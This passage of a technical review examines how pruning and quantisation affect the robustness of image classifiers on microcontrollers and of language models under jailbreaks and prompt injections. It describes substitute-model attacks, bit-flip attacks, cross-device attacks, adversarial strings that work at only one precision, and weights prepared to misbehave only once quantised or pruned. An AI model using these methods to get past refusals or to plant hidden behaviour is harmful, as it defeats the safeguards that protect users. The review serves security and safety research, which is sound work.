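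The targets were two small networks from a standard benchmark for microcontrollers. One classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other decides whether a picture from the Visual Wake Words dataset contains a person. The hardware was three STMicroelectronics Nucleo boards, each with a camera sensor. The substitutes agreed with the 8-bit networks on 79 to 84 percent of images. The table gives results for 1,000 test images at a budget of 8/255, with accuracies in percent and losses in percentage points.

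| Data and attack | 8-bit, clean | 8-bit, attacked | Loss | Full precision, clean | Full precision, attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.3 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 84.8 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 85.3 | 50.0 | 35.3 | 84.8 | 51.1 | 33.7 |
| Person detection, PGD | 86.1 | 75.7 | 10.4 | 86.5 | 74.4 | 12.1 |
| Person detection, FGSM | 86.1 | 73.4 | 12.7 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 11.0 |

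The paper states both that the attacks transfer equally well to 8-bit and full-precision networks and that they are less effective at full precision. The table supports the first statement, since the losses differ by less than three points and the full-precision network loses more in one row. With 1,000 images, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The second statement makes sense only as a comparison with other attacks. Square Attack, with an L∞ limit, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 82.2 points at full precision but only 5.2 points at 8 bits. The substitute attack has nearly the same effect at both precisions, so it looks weak beside Square Attack at full precision and strong at 8 bits. The paper concludes that the substitute attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. A simpler explanation is that the 8-bit network has much the same weaknesses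 as the original, but direct attacks have trouble finding them.

The comparison with Square Attack is uneven because the paper takes those figures from Costa and Pinto, who allowed changes of only about 0.01 per colour value, a third of the substitute attack's budget. Even so, Square Attack inputs made on the original network and transferred to the 8-bit network cut its accuracy to 29.9 percent, compared with 38.0 percent under the substitute attack. But making those inputs requires access to the original network, while the substitute attack requires only the device's outputs.

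The attacker in the study had a considerable advantage because the query images came from the target's own training data. Collecting the answers for CIFAR-10 would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board, so keeping a network's weights secret is not enough to protect it.

The attack was much weaker on person detection, which is closer to what the alarm company's camera does. The paper suggests that with only two classes, an image has to be changed more before it is misclassified. The substitutes were also less accurate, at 70 to 72 percent compared with about 86 percent for the target, which could explain the result equally well.

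### Hardware faults as a third factor

So far, the engineer has changed the weights before deployment and the attacker has changed the input. A hardware fault changes the weights again after deployment. If S is a mask with zeros for broken memory cells and ones for working cells, the device computes

F(x + δ; φ(W) ⊙ S)

The company may have tested φ(W) thoroughly, but it has not tested this network. S also differs between devices and can change as the hardware ages.

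*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, from August 2026, studies pruning, adversarial training and faults together. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with and without adversarial training. They pruned 20 to 80 percent of the adversarially trained network's weights by magnitude and retrained it. They simulated faults by setting randomly chosen remaining weights to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent for the adversarially trained networks, with a PGD budget of 0.3. Each figure is the average of five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

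| Weights pruned | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Without faults, pruning barely affected robustness, and clean accuracy stayed between 98.3 and 98.4 percent. When faults set 40 percent of the surviving weights to zero, the moderately pruned networks did best on average, but results varied so much between runs that this ranking is unreliable. With 80 percent faults, every network performed close to chance.

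The clearest effect of faults was on adversarially trained networks, whose clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of ordinary networks. The gap became noticeable at fault rates above 20 percent. The researchers suggest that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that is easily disturbed by changes to the weights, but they did not test this.

A stuck-at-zero fault sets a weight to zero, as pruning does, but it hits weights at random, and nobody retrains the network afterwards. This probably explains why the network tolerated 80 percent pruning much better than 80 percent faults. The simulation also placed every fault on a weight that had survived pruning. On a device that stores pruned weights as zeros, many faults would hit weights that are already zero and do no harm. The experiments did not include real chips or other kinds of fault, such as weights stuck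 at one.

### Deliberate bit flips

An attacker who flips stored bits looks for the most damaging bit in the most important weight, which a random fault is unlikely to hit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of an 8-bit weight with the value 85, or 01010101 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11010101, which represents −43. Flipping the last bit would change the weight only to 84. Zhang and colleagues also cite an attack that needed only one flipped bit on average.

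Rowhammer, a known attack, disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of the memory chip. The attacker doesn't change the input, so robust accuracy doesn't measure a network's vulnerability to it.

Quantisation limits the damage from each bit flip. A single flip moves an 8-bit weight by at most 128 quantisation steps, whereas flipping one exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point number can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Quantised networks are therefore harder to disrupt this way, but they remain vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that can prove, for a given set of inputs, that no permitted flip changes the result. They tested it on networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4- to 8-bit weights.

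### The same network on every device

If the company installs one network in all its cameras, an attacker who extracts it from a single camera can compute direct attacks on all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, call this a cross-node attack. In their tests, adversarial training had a defence rate of 0 percent against it. They probably counted only inputs that had already fooled the first device, which must also fool an identical network. Adversarial training may still make such inputs harder to find.

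Their defence, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the network by adding redundant units, splitting and merging layers, and slightly changing the weights. Rearranging the layers makes the original network harder to reconstruct, but a rearrangement that leaves every output the same also leaves every adversarial input effective, so only changes that affect the outputs can stop an attack on one version from working on others.

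At moderate strength, VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19 percent of attacks from one device to another and reduced accuracy by about 3 percent. Protection was much weaker when the attacker had the original network. Attacks computed on that network succeeded on the altered versions 80.03 percent of the time, compared with 45.51 percent for attacks from another device.

*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence, BMO, developed by many of the same researchers. BMO treats each row of weights as a vector and adds noise to its direction without changing its length. It stopped 68.68 percent of attacks on average. Rounding to 16 bits reduced the protection only slightly, from 58.34 to 55.30 percent at one noise level.

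BMO is not necessarily the better defence, because the two papers define a successful attack differently. The VeilNN tests count any wrong answer, while the BMO tests count only cases where the second device outputs the specific wrong class the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants a camera to label an intruder "cat" and it outputs "empty yard", the BMO tests count the attack as a failure, even though the camera has still missed the intruder.

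BMO also depends on keeping the original network secret. Even at the highest noise level, it stopped only 45.99 percent of attacks computed on that network. An attacker with several devices might come close to recovering the original by averaging their weights. If the noise on each device is independent, averaging the weights from 25 devices reduces the noise to about a fifth.

### Would different compression on each device help?

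The company could instead prune some cameras' networks and quantise others, as Matachana and colleagues suggested. Judging by their own tests, this would probably achieve little if all the versions start from the same trained original.

Rehman and Shafique's gradients allow a rough estimate for two differently pruned copies. The gradient of their half-pruned EEGNet had a cosine of 0.921 with the original's. If a second copy deviated equally far but in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the two copies would be about

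0.921 × 0.921 ≈ 0.85

A small attack computed on one copy would then keep about 85 percent of its strength on the other. Copies pruned by similar rules would share many deviations, so the attack would probably lose even less. For two 8-bit copies, the same calculation shows the attack keeping more than 99 percent of its strength.

The company's choice of attack could easily mislead it when it tests a mixed fleet. DeepFool transferred poorly to Costa and Pinto's 8-bit networks, so a test with it would make the fleet look safe even if AutoAttack inputs still worked on every camera. Differences between the networks may not protect the fleet either. In *Breaking TinyML*, attacks made with substitute networks removed more than half of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the substitutes had different architectures and disagreed with the target on about one image in six.

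Training a separate network for each group of cameras would make the networks differ more. But in the VeilNN tests, even retraining with different settings stopped only 44 percent of attacks at the smallest budget and 30 percent at the largest. Pruning designed to resist transfer, such as O'Brien Weiss's method, blocked most PGD inputs crafted against the original network, but those experiments did not test transfer between two differently pruned copies. The company would also have to measure the clean and robust accuracy of every version, and an attacker who extracted the network from one camera could still attack that camera directly.

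## Compressed language models under adversarial prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker replaces characters, words or sentences, or adds a string to the prompt. The perturbation budget ε has no direct equivalent here, because a token cannot be changed by 0.03 the way a pixel's brightness can. The attacker can still use the gradient to choose which tokens to try, but then has to test the candidates. The change can be easy to notice, because often only the model reads the prompt.

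A language model can fail in more ways than a classifier. It may give a wrong answer, comply with a harmful request that it should refuse (a jailbreak), or obey instructions that an attacker has slipped into its input (a prompt injection). A fast way to detect a jailbreak is to search the reply for typical refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if there are none. A slower method is to have another language model judge the reply, and the two methods can disagree widely. Most studies also count a success when the model would have answered the request without any attack. A higher success rate after compression may therefore mean that the model refuses less in general, rather than that adversarial changes affect it more.

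### Quantisation and fine-tuning together

In *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) tested six small open models that answer cybersecurity questions. They rounded the weights from 16 bits to the 4-bit NF4 format, fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions, or did both. A testing tool used GPT-3.5 to write 50 or 100 prompt injections about cybercrime for each version, and GPT-3.5 also judged the replies. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for the models without fine-tuning.

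| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 76 |
| Phi-3.5 | 35 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 93 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 75 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 83 | 92 |

Llama and Qwen account for almost three quarters of the total increase. The increases for the other four models were 9 to 18 points. The tool wrote new prompts for each version. Chance differences between these prompts can hardly explain a rise from 5 to 80 percent, but a systematic difference in the prompts or the set-up might.

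Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from about 70 to over 97 percent. It also raised the average attack success rate, from 52.25 percent for the unmodified models to 76.25 or 84.08 percent, depending on the training questions. The rate was 77.92 percent for models that were only quantised, and 71.58 and 64.58 percent for models that were both quantised and fine-tuned. Gungor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a quantised model improves its robustness. This holds compared with quantisation alone, but the fine-tuned quantised models were still easier to attack than the unmodified originals.

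### Differences of a few prompts

In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the same 4-bit format had almost no effect. They gave 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, to the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and searched its replies for refusal phrases. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

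| Format | Jailbreak success (%) | Successes out of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.27 | 17 |
| 16-bit | 3.08 | 16 |
| 8-bit | 4.81 | 25 |
| 4-bit, FP4 | 4.04 | 21 |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 2.69 | 14 |

These figures do not establish the claim that quantisation alone can slightly raise the success rate. Song and colleagues, who make the claim, report no error bars. For 17 successes out of 520, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 5.2 percent, which includes every other figure in the table.

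A paired comparison would be more sensitive, because every version received the same instructions. The 8-bit version complied with eight more instructions than the 32-bit one, but the totals do not show how many replies changed in each direction. If eight changed from refusal to compliance and none changed back, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If eleven changed to compliance and three to refusal, the figure would be almost 6 percent.

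Some replies change between runs even without compression. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse flips when the same prompt is repeated. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1 to 23.6 percent as the sampling became more random. A difference of eight prompts in 520, or 1.5 percent, is small by comparison.

Song's paper is mainly about a different threat, in which a publisher prepares weights that misbehave only after a user quantises them. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) found that the same can be done with pruning. These attacks require control of the model before its release but no special prompt, whereas an adversarial input works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

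### A 4-bit model that refuses more

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran the paired comparison on the same Llama model, with 400 fixed jailbreak prompts and the most likely token at every step. The 16-bit original complied with 45.0 percent of them and the 4-bit version with 34.8 percent. If b prompts succeed only on the original and c only on the compressed model, the change in the success rate for n prompts is

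change = (c − b) / n

At 4 bits, b was 54 and c was 13, so the change was −41/400, or −10.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −14.0 to −6.2. At 8 bits the change was −1.3 points, and the interval included zero. When a second judge model scored the responses, the drop at 4 bits was 7.2 points.

The 4-bit model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it was not simply safer. Other models did not change in the same way. When Kaya forced replies to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the share of harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent after 4-bit quantisation. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

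To find out whether any change of the same size to the weights would have had these effects, Kaya built further versions of the two models that had shifted. With E = φ(W) − W for the rounding errors, their weights were

W + a·E

Setting a = 1 reproduces the quantised model, and a = −1 reverses every error. In other versions, Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups of weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. For the Llama model, compliance fell by 5.8 points at a = 0.5 and rose by 3.7 at a = −1, although the rise was not significant. The six shuffled and random versions lowered compliance by only 1.1 points on average. Kaya concludes that the direction of the shift depends on the particular rounding errors and not just on their size.

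That conclusion is less certain for Llama than for Qwen. The three shuffled Llama versions shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, on average almost half the real shift. The three with random noise shifted by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 points. Six versions are too few to show how large a shift an arbitrary change of this size can cause.

### Why audits disagree

Two 4-bit versions of one model can behave differently if the particular rounding errors matter. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models in up to eight quantised formats. AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample data to choose the 4-bit values, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests by 22.7 and 20.9 percentage points. In Kaya's tests with jailbreak prompts, the AWQ version of that model showed no significant change and the GPTQ version complied 5.2 points less often. The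 two studies used different prompts and software, so their results do not contradict each other, but a company could not use either to predict how its own version would behave.

The two studies agree better on Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the llama.cpp software. It changed the judge-scored refusal rate by at most 2.73 points in Kadadekar's six models and caused no significant shift in the two that Kaya tested. Kaya reports that *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) also found little change at 4 bits, with some models refusing more.

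Ordinary quality checks miss many of the safety losses from compression, much as clean accuracy misses losses of robustness in image classifiers. In Kadadekar's tests, refusal rates for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of the 11 model versions quantised with AWQ or GPTQ, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose. A second judge model did not change the classification of these versions, but no human checked the labels, and the largest models had about 7 billion parameters.

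Compressing other parts of the computation can have the same effect. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache as it generates text. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the values in this cache in eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* reports that approximating activations, including by quantisation, consistently reduced safety in ten models.

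Compression can also make models either more or less robust when the failure is a wrong answer. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) edited characters, words and sentences in programming tasks and compared 12 models before and after quantisation. Quantisation generally made models with 1 to 3 billion parameters more robust and usually made those with more than 7 billion less robust. The CodeGen family was an exception.

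### Pruned language models

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed half the weights from two Llama models. Besides magnitude pruning they used Wanda, a method that gives each weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

X_j contains the values that the weight multiplies on a set of sample texts, so pruning can keep a small weight if its inputs are large. The sample texts were either harmful requests paired with refusals or ordinary instructions. The table shows how often fixed, precomputed adversarial strings succeeded on 100 harmful requests.

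| Version | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1 |
| Wanda, samples with refusals | 13 | 4 |
| Wanda, ordinary samples | 24 | 13 |
| Magnitude pruning | 35 | – |

With 100 requests, the difference between 9 and 13 percent could easily be chance, but the increases to 24 and 13 percent with ordinary samples are less likely to be. When the samples contain no refusals, Wanda may remove weights that matter mainly for refusing. *Q-resafe* (2025) likewise found that attack success rose more when the data used during quantisation were harmful.

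The result for the magnitude-pruned Llama-2 is harder to interpret. The model failed to refuse 60 percent of the requests even without an adversarial string, but the test left out the usual chat format and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) shows that a damaged model can produce a lot of nonsense. Rounding Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits increased the share of highly repetitive replies from 3 to 42 percent, and the share of harmful requests that the model appeared to fulfil from 57 to 78 percent. Over-compression, which made Rehman and Shafique's brain-signal network look robust, can therefore make a language model look jailbroken.

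*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong and colleagues, found quantised language models considerably more trustworthy than pruned ones. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it also found that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness. To explain the difference between quantised and pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili point to a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. In their tests, pruning usually changed the layer or token position at which they found this direction, and quantisation did not. But an intact direction does not guarantee refusals. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions, the direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with the original model's, even where most refusals had disappeared.

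### Strings that work at only one precision

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that adversarial strings can transfer between language models. Transfer seems to be easier between models with a shared origin. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports strings that succeeded 48 to 61 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B, the model they were optimised for, 25 to 36 percent on the larger Qwen3-32B, and less than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A quantised copy is much closer to its original than Qwen3-32B is to Qwen3-4B, so strings should transfer well between copy and original. Measuring how often they transfer would test this, but researchers have mostly searched for strings that do not transfer.

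Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for a string for each of 50 harmful requests that a model refuses at one precision and answers at another. When they compared 16-bit and 8-bit integers, they found one for 98 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the model. When they compared two 16-bit floating-point formats, bfloat16 and float16, they found one for 68 to 96 percent. Two copies of a model at the same precision gave identical outputs, so the difference in precision caused the disagreements.

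These rates measure how often a search for disagreements between the two versions succeeds, not how often an ordinary attack fails to transfer. The search targets the narrow region where the versions differ, close to the boundary between refusing and answering. Strings optimised at only one precision caused a disagreement for 50 percent of requests with Vicuna-7B, but only 8 percent with Llama-2-7B. The search still succeeded for 52 to 72 percent of requests when the roles of the two floating-point formats were reversed, so the results do not show that lower precision is less safe.

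Agnihotri and colleagues tried the harder task of finding a single string that would make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply with many requests while the 16-bit original refused them. They optimised the string on 24 requests and tested it on 426 others. The table shows the percentage of replies that each scoring method counted as compliance.

| Model and scoring | Without the string | With the string |
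|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, judge model | 35.92 | 32.63 |
| 4-bit, judge model | 44.13 | 46.24 |
| 16-bit, refusal phrases | 38.26 | 44.60 |
| 4-bit, refusal phrases | 46.24 | 80.05 |

The string looks like a powerful attack on the 4-bit model alone when replies are checked for refusal phrases. But when a judge model assessed the replies for harm, the string produced only nine more harmful replies out of 426, and the study gives no confidence intervals. Agnihotri and colleagues explain that they had optimised the string only for an agreeable opening. Many of the 4-bit model's replies therefore began by agreeing but contained little or nothing harmful.
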